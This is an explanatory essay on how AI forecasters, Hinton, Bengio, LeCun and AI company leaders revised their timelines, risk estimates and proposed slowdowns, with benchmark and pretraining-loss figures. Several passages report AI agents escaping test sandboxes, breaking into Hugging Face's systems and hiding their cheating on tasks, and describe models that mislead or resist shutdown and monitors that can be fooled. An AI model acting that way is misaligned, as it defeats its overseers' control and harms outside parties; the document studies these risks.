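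Cotra's mistake came from the period she extrapolated from. Starting from five hours, the 2019 to 2025 trend gives about 16 hours after a year, the faster trend since 2024 gives 43, and the trend of 2025 alone gives 54. Cotra had used two doublings a year as a rule of thumb and added a little. She concluded that she would have done better to look only at the previous year. That may be good advice when progress is speeding up, but it would make forecasts too high if progress slowed.

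Cotra more than quadrupled her forecast of the time horizon but kept the chance of automated AI research at 10%. She considered long software tasks weak evidence about the research judgement that full automation would also need. Other forecasters had told her in January that 10% was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. She did not restate the 0.5% risk of losing control or propose a new precaution.

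In July, *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the same blog, Planned Obsolescence, supported part of Plan A. It describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries take the time they need. Its subtitle argues for openness: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The post responded to the plan, and nothing in the earlier record shows that the spring's surprisingly fast progress led to this support.

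Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for similar reasons raised the chance he gave to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30% (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026).

Greenblatt was most surprised by AI's performance on large programming jobs whose results are easy and cheap to check. An AI can write tests for such a job and keep correcting its work until it passes, so occasional mistakes do little damage. He had expected AI's time horizon on these jobs to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times as long. Using tools he built, AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful human work on each of two software projects. It did far worse on a hard research problem because it was bad at finding and choosing good ideas. He thought this kind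 of judgement was improving much more slowly than other skills, which is one reason his estimate stayed below 50%.

The post contains no policy advice and gives no probability of catastrophe. But a few months after revising his dates, Greenblatt publicly backed an international slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he co-wrote with five others. We can't tell whether he would have done so without the revision. His median for AI that is more valuable than all the human researchers at a leading AI company was early 2031, a year later than Cotra's, so people can endorse parts of the same plan without agreeing on dates.

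### What 421 forecasters got right and wrong about 2025

Cotra also came third in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Around the end of 2024, the website asked 421 people what AI would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes most of the respondents as junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the 2047 forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

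| Measure for the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
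| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most benchmarks. It was too low for hacking and far too low for revenue, even though the forecasters were more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Their accuracy on FrontierMath is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced a score of 24% while the survey was open, and some forecasters may already have known that the 2% score was out of date.

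Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Like the tournament's early results, a year of benchmark scores gave little evidence about whose long-term view was better.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the levels in its own scheme for classifying dangerous abilities. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the ability of models to act on their own would do the same. For biological and similar weapons, the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance of a move from medium to high. All three increases happened.

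If an event happens after a 30% forecast, the forecast is not a bad miss, since such events should happen three times in ten. The forecasters' reasons are more informative than the number. Many argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI agrees. But the risk level would also be high if a model gave someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, and they did not expect that either. Some also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to announce a higher risk.

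Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard for helping people with basic training. The novice trial, in which AI barely helped, is a reason for caution about this conclusion. But the trial used older models, and a company has to classify a new model before anyone can run an eight-week trial of it. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that the forecasters misjudged how the company would assess the model, but weaker evidence that they misjudged the danger.

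Most of these people expected machines to surpass humans at everything within about 15 years, and were worried about it. They still made the same kind of error as the biosecurity experts who misjudged the virology test. Expecting fast progress in general did not lead them to expect it in biology that year. The survey had no questions about which precautions they supported, and no new risk estimates were collected after the results, so it can't show whether the surprise changed either.

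## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. They had similar expertise and saw the same products when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. By the summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio expected human-level AI within about five to 20 years and were warning that it could end in catastrophe. LeCun disagreed then and still does. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

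None of the three regularly publishes a median date as Kokotajlo and Lifland do, so the record of their views comes from essays and interviews. Hinton mostly changed his date. Bengio changed his date first and his view of the danger soon afterwards. He has since become more hopeful, though he does not expect AI any later. LeCun thinks the progress that impressed the other two was the wrong kind.

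### Hinton was already worried in 2015

At a scientific meeting described in a 2015 New Yorker article, Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. When the writer asked whether people could control it, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can do so because biology has wired its mother to respond, but that less intelligent beings have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

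In the spring of 2023, Hinton shortened his forecast for when machines would become more intelligent than people. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told the New York Times, in an interview quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, adding that he obviously no longer thought so. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether this would happen. On Twitter that week he gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

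His reason concerned how machines learn. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he believed brains were better than the networks he built to imitate them. He came to think that digital machines have an advantage in sharing knowledge that no brain can match. Each brain has different connections, so people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through words or demonstration. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share the changes in their connections, so every copy gains what any one of them learned.

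Bengio repeats this argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) and puts the information rate of speech at 39 bits per second. A model with a trillion connections, each stored in 16 bits, holds 16 trillion bits. Two computers with a fast link could exchange all of them in a few minutes, while two people talking would need about 13,000 years at that rate.

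The argument implies an earlier date, because machines may not have to become more like brains before they overtake us. It also implies that human-level AI is more dangerous, because machines that share knowledge so quickly would soon pass the human level. Hinton therefore changed his view of the danger as well as the timing. But his remarks in 2015 show that he already doubted people could control such machines when he still thought they were half a century away.

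Hinton announced at the start of May 2023 that he had resigned from Google. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he said he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". He had not signed that March's open letter calling for a pause, and the New York Times reported that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned, so anyone tracking his public statements would have dated his change of mind too late.

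### A probability meant as a warning

Hinton's later forecasts have changed little. In a lecture at Oxford in early 2024, reported by Analytics India Magazine, he gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. In August 2025 he called "between five and 20 years" a reasonable bet for AGI, according to CNN's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025), the same range he gave in 2023. He probably uses the range as a rough phrase and does not recalculate it. Taken literally, it would mean that his expected dates moved two years later, from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, during a period of fast progress.

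His risk estimate is similarly rough. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), reports that in 2023 he put the chance of AI having catastrophic consequences at about 10%, and raised the figure a year later. In an October 2026 interview with the Guardian, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Extinction is narrower than catastrophe, so his worry may have grown by more than the difference between the two numbers.

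Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained a month earlier that the number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and compared it to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. This is a fair defence of the warning, but we can't use the figure as we used the panel's conditional forecasts, because someone who gives a number to convey seriousness has little reason to adjust it after each piece of news.

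In November 2026 two headlines appeared to give Hinton a much shorter timeline. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a "three-year alarm bell" after lectures by Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to the headline of *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), the Nobel laureate warns that AI will kill us in three years. But the article quotes Hinton saying something milder, that he has been going around telling people these machines are getting smarter than us and we should really worry. The headline is poor evidence that he has abandoned the 10% to 20% estimate he gave a month earlier, as he would have done if he now thought extinction likely by 2029.

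The precautions Hinton supports have become more specific. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) reports that when he left Google, he said researchers should slow AI development until they understood the risks better. In August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards people, the one exception he had allowed ten years earlier. That October he and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

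Hinton briefed US senators in September 2026 and gave his most detailed proposal so far in an interview the following month. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), he wants frontier AI developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must for a new medicine, with independent experts assessing the evidence. He also thinks that AI development will not stop, and that AI is too valuable to science, medicine and education for people to refuse it.

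Hinton thinks there may be only one or two years left to prepare. This estimate is about when governments must start, so human-level AI could still arrive later. But a new regulator usually takes longer than two years to set up, so the regulator he proposes may come too late for the first models it is meant to control.

### What had held Bengio back

Bengio knew the arguments about AI risk long before he acted on them. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI and understood its reasoning, but he did not change his research or his belief that AI was on a good path overall. He explains in the 2023 essay that he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", so society would enjoy many benefits first. He also assumed that human-level AI would work differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance.

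When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability his own research was trying to add to neural networks, though its design had probably not changed fundamentally. He and others had written papers on what such networks were missing, and now it seemed that more computing power and data could supply some of it. He cut his timeline for human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had not worried before mainly because he thought there was plenty of time, and the unexpectedly fast progress removed that reason.

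### The pause letter of March 2023

Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 29 March 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter asked AI companies to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not. Russell also signed. LeCun refused because he disagreed with the letter's premise.

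Bengio's statement that spring, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, links the timing error to the precaution more directly than anything else in the three men's record. He wrote that there had been "an unexpected acceleration" and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Because laws and regulators take time to put in place, he argued, the technology's earlier arrival would mean either putting them in place faster or slowing its development.

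In that statement he was more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. He thought it was technically wrong to say that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He considered it likely, and "very dangerous", that malicious or careless people would do harm with such models and their successors within a few years. He also mentioned machines with harmful goals, but treated them as a longer-term and less certain risk.

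By August, Bengio had read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had first revised his expected date and then endorsed the pause, both before the fear of losing control, for which he is now known, became central to his thinking. This order differs from the usual account, in which an expert sees faster progress, raises their risk estimate and only then looks for a remedy.

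He said the letter had only a slim chance of persuading companies, but he wanted it to start a public discussion. A person may support a precaution because they think it will work, or only because they think asking for it will help, and a list of signatures does not show which.

His later proposals go further. In 2023 he called for governments to register AI developers and regulate them like makers of medicines or aircraft. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he described a treaty under which countries would build advanced AI only with strong assurances of safety, would not use it to dominate others, and would share its benefits. The United States and China would not trust each other to comply, so he also wants more research on ways to verify such an agreement.

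### An AI that predicts without wanting anything

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero is developing what he calls Scientist AI. Companies train most of today's leading models partly by rewarding them for achieving goals, which can teach a model to mislead people or resist shutdown if that helps. A Scientist AI would instead learn only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, compared it to a weather-forecasting model that has no preference about whether it rains.

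Such a system could first serve as a guardrail. Before another company's AI agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of various harms, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high. Companies already use monitors like this, but Bengio sees a weakness in both common types. A small monitor may be less intelligent than the agent and so easy to fool, while a large language model used as a monitor may have hidden goals.

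In the second stage, Bengio would build a safe agent by using the same predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. An agent trained separately from the guardrail could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio would therefore train both as a single network, have it estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, and reject actions for which that uncertainty was too high.

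He says he can prove that, under certain conditions, such a system would have a vanishingly small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own. Roughly, training starts with a network that cannot do anything and penalises every departure from honest prediction, so it never pushes the network towards a harmful skill. The proof covers only what an AI does of its own accord, so it offers no protection against people who use the system to do harm or who remove the guardrail.

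This work has made Bengio more hopeful. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", but *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. In April he attributed the change mainly to about eight months of mathematical work. He now thinks a worldwide dictatorship built on AI is probably more likely than a loss of control, because he can see a technical way to prevent loss of control.

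His timeline doesn't explain the change. The Singju Post (2026) summarises a February interview in which he was more optimistic but still thought AI could match human planning much sooner than many people expect. According to Futurism, he has put catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away, which is close to his 2023 range. So his estimate of one risk fell while his expected date stayed about the same. We can't say how far it fell, because he gave a 20% probability of catastrophe in 2023 and now refuses to give a number. We also don't know whether his estimate of the total risk fell, because he now takes the risk of dictatorship more seriously.

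His public warnings still became more urgent during 2026. In September he said humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). In an open letter for Transformer, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he wrote that "we need to slow down" and asked safety-minded staff to resign. He also wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that people can control. Seven weeks later he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

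These statements are consistent if his hope depends on having enough time. As an invented example, suppose the risk of losing control is 5% if companies adopt a safe design before they build superintelligence and 25% if they don't. Someone who puts the chance of timely adoption at 20% faces a total risk of 21%. If new mathematics raises that chance to 50%, the total risk falls to 15%. If the companies then speed up and the chance drops to 30%, the total risk rises to 19%. Someone whose estimates changed this way could be more hopeful than in 2023 and more alarmed than six months ago.

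His research also gives him a stronger reason to want a slowdown, because he has a specific use for the extra time. LawZero could use it to build large systems, which it currently lacks the computing power to do, and to show companies that adopting its design would make their models only slightly less capable. Critics doubt that LawZero can do this before the companies' own models become too powerful.

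Bengio's support for precautions may not depend much on his risk estimate. In April he said that he could not accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying. By that standard, a fall from 20% to 5% would change none of the measures he supports. In 2023 he was less absolute, writing that people should weigh long-term risks by how likely they are. These positions are compatible, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is still a very large expected loss.

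### Why LeCun thinks language models are a dead end

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He is building "world models", systems that learn how the world behaves and predict what will happen if they act. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026.

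A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun thinks this cannot produce an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, real reasoning or the ability to plan, all of which he considers necessary for human-level intelligence. In talks he compares a model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 100 trillion bytes. That is similar to all the text used to train a large model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Since the child has learned how objects move and the model has not, he concludes that text is the wrong training material.

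His alternative predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A machine could then predict the results of several actions and choose the best. He expects this to take new science as well as larger computers.

If LeCun is right, language models should keep improving at writing, programming and mathematics, where text and symbols contain most of what they need. High scores on tests of these skills are then about as likely whether or not the models are on the way to human-level intelligence, so by Bayes' rule he should barely change his view. Narayanan and Kapoor also discount benchmark scores, but mainly because they think the tests measure real work poorly. LeCun should change his view more if a language model learned an unfamiliar physical task as quickly as a teenager learns to drive.

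However, some progress counts against another of LeCun's arguments, which is that mistakes accumulate as a model writes. If each word has a 1% chance of taking an answer off course and the model cannot recover, a 500-word answer has less than a 1% chance of staying correct. This implies that AI should fail badly at long tasks. But METR's time horizons have grown quickly, and models now find and fix many of their own errors, which his argument assumes they can't do.

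In a podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that the object moves when you push the table, but he thought that no text explained this and that even a far larger language model would not learn it. Within about a year, models could answer the question correctly. He can reply that answering a question about a table is different from understanding tables. This may be true, but it would be more convincing if he had said beforehand which answers would count as understanding.

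LeCun's timelines are closer to Hinton's and Bengio's than his reputation suggests. In March 2024 he said human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October he wrote that it would take several years, if not a decade, and possibly far more. The shorter part of that range overlaps with the five to 20 years that Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023, although LeCun expects a different kind of machine.

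The larger disagreement is about what happens once advanced AI exists. LeCun does not think intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and he expects engineers to give machines goals that include limits on what they may do. A person with that view has no reason to worry more if the expected arrival date moves closer. Bengio also expects that engineers can make AI safe, but he wants to begin with a system that has no goals, and he doubts companies will take the time.

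LeCun's opposition to regulation does depend on when more capable AI arrives. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debating existential risk was premature until someone had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat, and that regulating research would be counterproductive. He would regulate products that use AI instead. If someone built a system that learned as well as a cat sooner than he expects, his objection that the debate is premature would no longer hold, even if he still saw no danger of extinction.

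He also supports the open release of models, which the French site Developpez contrasts with Anthropic's support for strict regulation in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). His main argument is that a few companies should not control the systems through which people will get most of their information. Bengio also fears a concentration of power, but he now wants governments to control the most powerful systems together. Before 2023, he writes, he had never considered that some code should not be available to everyone.

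### Three interpretations of the rogue agents

In 2026 AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All three men commented within about a month. Hinton said events people had recently dismissed as fantasy had now happened. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio treated the incident as the latest case of a long-standing problem, AI that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. According to Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, meaning poorly secured test environments.

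LeCun's explanation covers how the agents got out, but not why they tried or why, in Bengio's account, they attempted to avoid detection while cheating on their tasks. But better sandboxes are a useful precaution whether LeCun or Bengio is right, and building them would take much less time than negotiating a treaty.

The table sets out the record for each man.

| | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
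| **Date:** human-level AI, before ChatGPT | 30 to 50 years or longer | Decades to centuries | – |
| **Date:** after ChatGPT | 5 to 20 years | 5 to 20 years | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer |
| **Risk:** 2023 | About 10%, catastrophe | 20%, catastrophe | Thought the debate premature |
| **Risk:** 2026 | 10% to 20%, extinction | Gives no number, but more hopeful about control | "Zero concerns" about extinction |
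| **Precaution:** 2023 | Slower development | A six-month pause and regulation | Rules for products, not research |
| **Precaution:** 2026 | Proof of safety before release | A slowdown, a treaty and Scientist AI | Open release |

Hinton's and Bengio's forecast dates are close, and their 2023 risk estimates were fairly similar, but they emphasise different precautions. Hinton accepts that development will continue and wants somebody to check each model, while Bengio asks people to stop helping the companies that build the models.

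### How far to trust their accounts

Bengio's account of his change of mind has become simpler over time. In the 2023 essay, his concern "gradually grew" over the winter and spring, after he first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes. He told Time much the same that year. In the October 2026 letter, the conflict "became too much" when ChatGPT came out, and "at that moment" he felt he had no choice.

The cause he gives has also changed. When he signed the pause letter, he wrote about acceleration and competition between companies. By August 2023 he was also writing about his grandchild, and in 2026 he said that love for his children had overcome an unconscious wish to look away. All of these can be true, and he would have had little reason to discuss his family in a statement about regulation. But someone who read only the latest version would think he changed his mind suddenly and mostly for emotional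 reasons, and would miss that he had revised his forecast first. In every version, he says he had not worried before because he thought the danger was remote.

The three men also had something to gain or lose. Hinton spoke freely only once he had left Google. LeCun defended open release while he worked for Meta, which published its models, but he has kept that position since leaving, so loyalty to his employer was probably not his only reason. His new company will be worth far more if language models turn out to be a dead end. Bengio's LawZero has received about CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Its case for more money is strongest if the danger is great and its solution is promising, and Bengio now says both are true. He admits that people, "including me", want to feel good about their work.

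Such motives don't show who is right. Bengio's interviewer at 80,000 Hours pointed out that sceptics make the same kind of accusation when they say worried people have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that each argument needs its own answer.

Three people are too few to show how experts in general react when AI advances faster than they expected. They also differ in age, employer and temperament, and any of these could explain their responses as well as their theories do. Hinton was 75 and in a position to resign. Bengio thinks changing direction was easier for established scientists like the two of them than for his students, who worry about their careers and salaries.

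Journalists also have more reason to interview a famous scientist who has turned against his life's work than one who has only brought his forecast date forward by a few years. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical forecast date moved 13 years earlier and the average risk estimate fell, which suggests that scientists of the second kind are more common.

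## AI company staff and leaders who asked for slower development in 2026

Hinton called for slower AI development after leaving Google. In 2026, employees and some leaders of the leading AI companies made similar requests while still in their jobs. Employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

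Amodei says that AI began to advance "drastically faster" around the summer of 2026. That summer, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. The order of events suggests that worry about pace came first at Anthropic and that the break-ins mattered more at OpenAI. It is harder to show that the pace surprised either company's leaders, because Amodei had said two years earlier that AI might become very powerful by 2026.

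| | Precaution requested | When it would apply | What the authors wrote about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees, July** | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | Start work now, and use the tools if necessary | Automated research might speed progress up |
| **Amodei, September** | Outside evaluators inside companies, then limits on pace agreed among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments | Now | Progress had been much faster since summer |
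| **Amodei, November** | Five legal requirements, including a wait before a new model can help build the next | When a company trains a significantly more capable model, or its safeguards lag behind its models | "Everything is happening faster" |
| **Altman and Brockman, November** | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed people | At each new level of capability | AI was already speeding up science, but their main concern was human control |

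### Tools, evaluators and a waiting period

The employees' request was the mildest. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people had signed by the end of the first day, including Amodei and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of them are anonymous. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as another signatory.

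The signatories argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes their view that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". They were preparing for a possible acceleration, not reporting that a forecast had failed. OpenAI's statement of support put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Someone who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could still have signed, because the tools might take years to develop.

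In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. He wanted outside evaluators, such as METR, to have nearly the same access as employees so they could check whether a company was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access. Limits on pace would come later because, without government support, companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models became critically capable.

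In his November essay, he proposed requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait. He wanted the delay to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds still better AI, from running without human involvement. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

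In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much extra time these measures would provide, assuming that the legal waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
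| Wait of 14 days, throughout AI's rapid improvement | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect, because research continues in the meantime. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. In April, Lifland had brought his AGI forecast forward by about a year and a half. Even the legal waiting period would offset less than a third of that change.

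Lifland thinks several years of slowdown are necessary and would pause AI research as soon as possible, then use the pause to negotiate with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 km/h after the 14-day pledge. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

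Altman and Brockman would tie the precaution to capability instead of a number of days. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each agreed limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, so someone who expected it in 2060 could accept it too. Downes (2026) objects in his commentary *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

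### What they supported before 2026

Amodei did not want a pause in 2023, when Bengio signed the open letter calling for one. Amodei writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth slowing down to study.

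Bengio and Amodei supported a similar precaution for different reasons. Bengio had relied on having decades to prepare, and he wanted to slow down once he thought that time was gone. Amodei thought early caution would be wasted, so he waited until models were capable enough for researchers to learn something from them. Amodei's argument doesn't require a timing error. Someone who had predicted the arrival of such models to the month could have opposed a pause in 2023 and supported slower development in 2026.

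In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic had also committed to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Someone who held that view in 2023 and asks for a slowdown now may have changed their mind only about whether the condition has been met.

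Anthropic's requests to governments became stricter. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company's earlier requests for transparency laws, chip export controls and better data on jobs were no longer enough. By November he wanted governments to be able to block a company's internal training as well as its releases.

Altman has been less consistent. In May 2023 he asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Models had improved a great deal in between, so faster progress alone can't explain his changes of position. Competition with China and a new US administration may have mattered more in 2025.

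### Pretraining loss and what it measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next piece of text, roughly a word or part of a word. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 100% has a loss of zero. If it always gives 50%, its loss is 0.69 in natural logarithms, and if it always gives 25%, its loss is 1.39.

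In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November and proposed that companies use loss to set shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and newer models are below 0.8. If these losses use natural logarithms and are averaged over each piece of text, the typical probability that a model gave to the right piece rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to more than 45% with the newer models. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects more transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

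In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated how quickly pretraining loss had fallen, using OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

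At the old rate, loss would take about two years and nine months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, compared with less than five months at the new rate. If the faster decline continues and Pachocki is right about which abilities appear at 0.70, a forecaster who had extended the 2022 to 2025 trend would have expected those abilities more than two years too late.

The figures also surprised people who thought pretraining had reached its limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare evidence from inside a company that pretraining had not plateaued. But they come from one company and one kind of text. A model could become better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving equally at medicine or persuasion. A loss that falls seven times as fast also does not mean that useful abilities grow at the same rate.

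Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his own company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write useful programs. A developer at the limit could keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, for example by leaving text similar to the test text out of training so that their loss on the test stays high.

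His objections are about how to measure progress, not whether to slow it. He wants shared measures for pacing and writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But agreeing on that principle would not be enough to enforce a limit, because if the measure misses a jump in ability, a company could pass the agreed level without triggering any safeguard.

### Google DeepMind's report of steady progress

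Google DeepMind gave a different account in October. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

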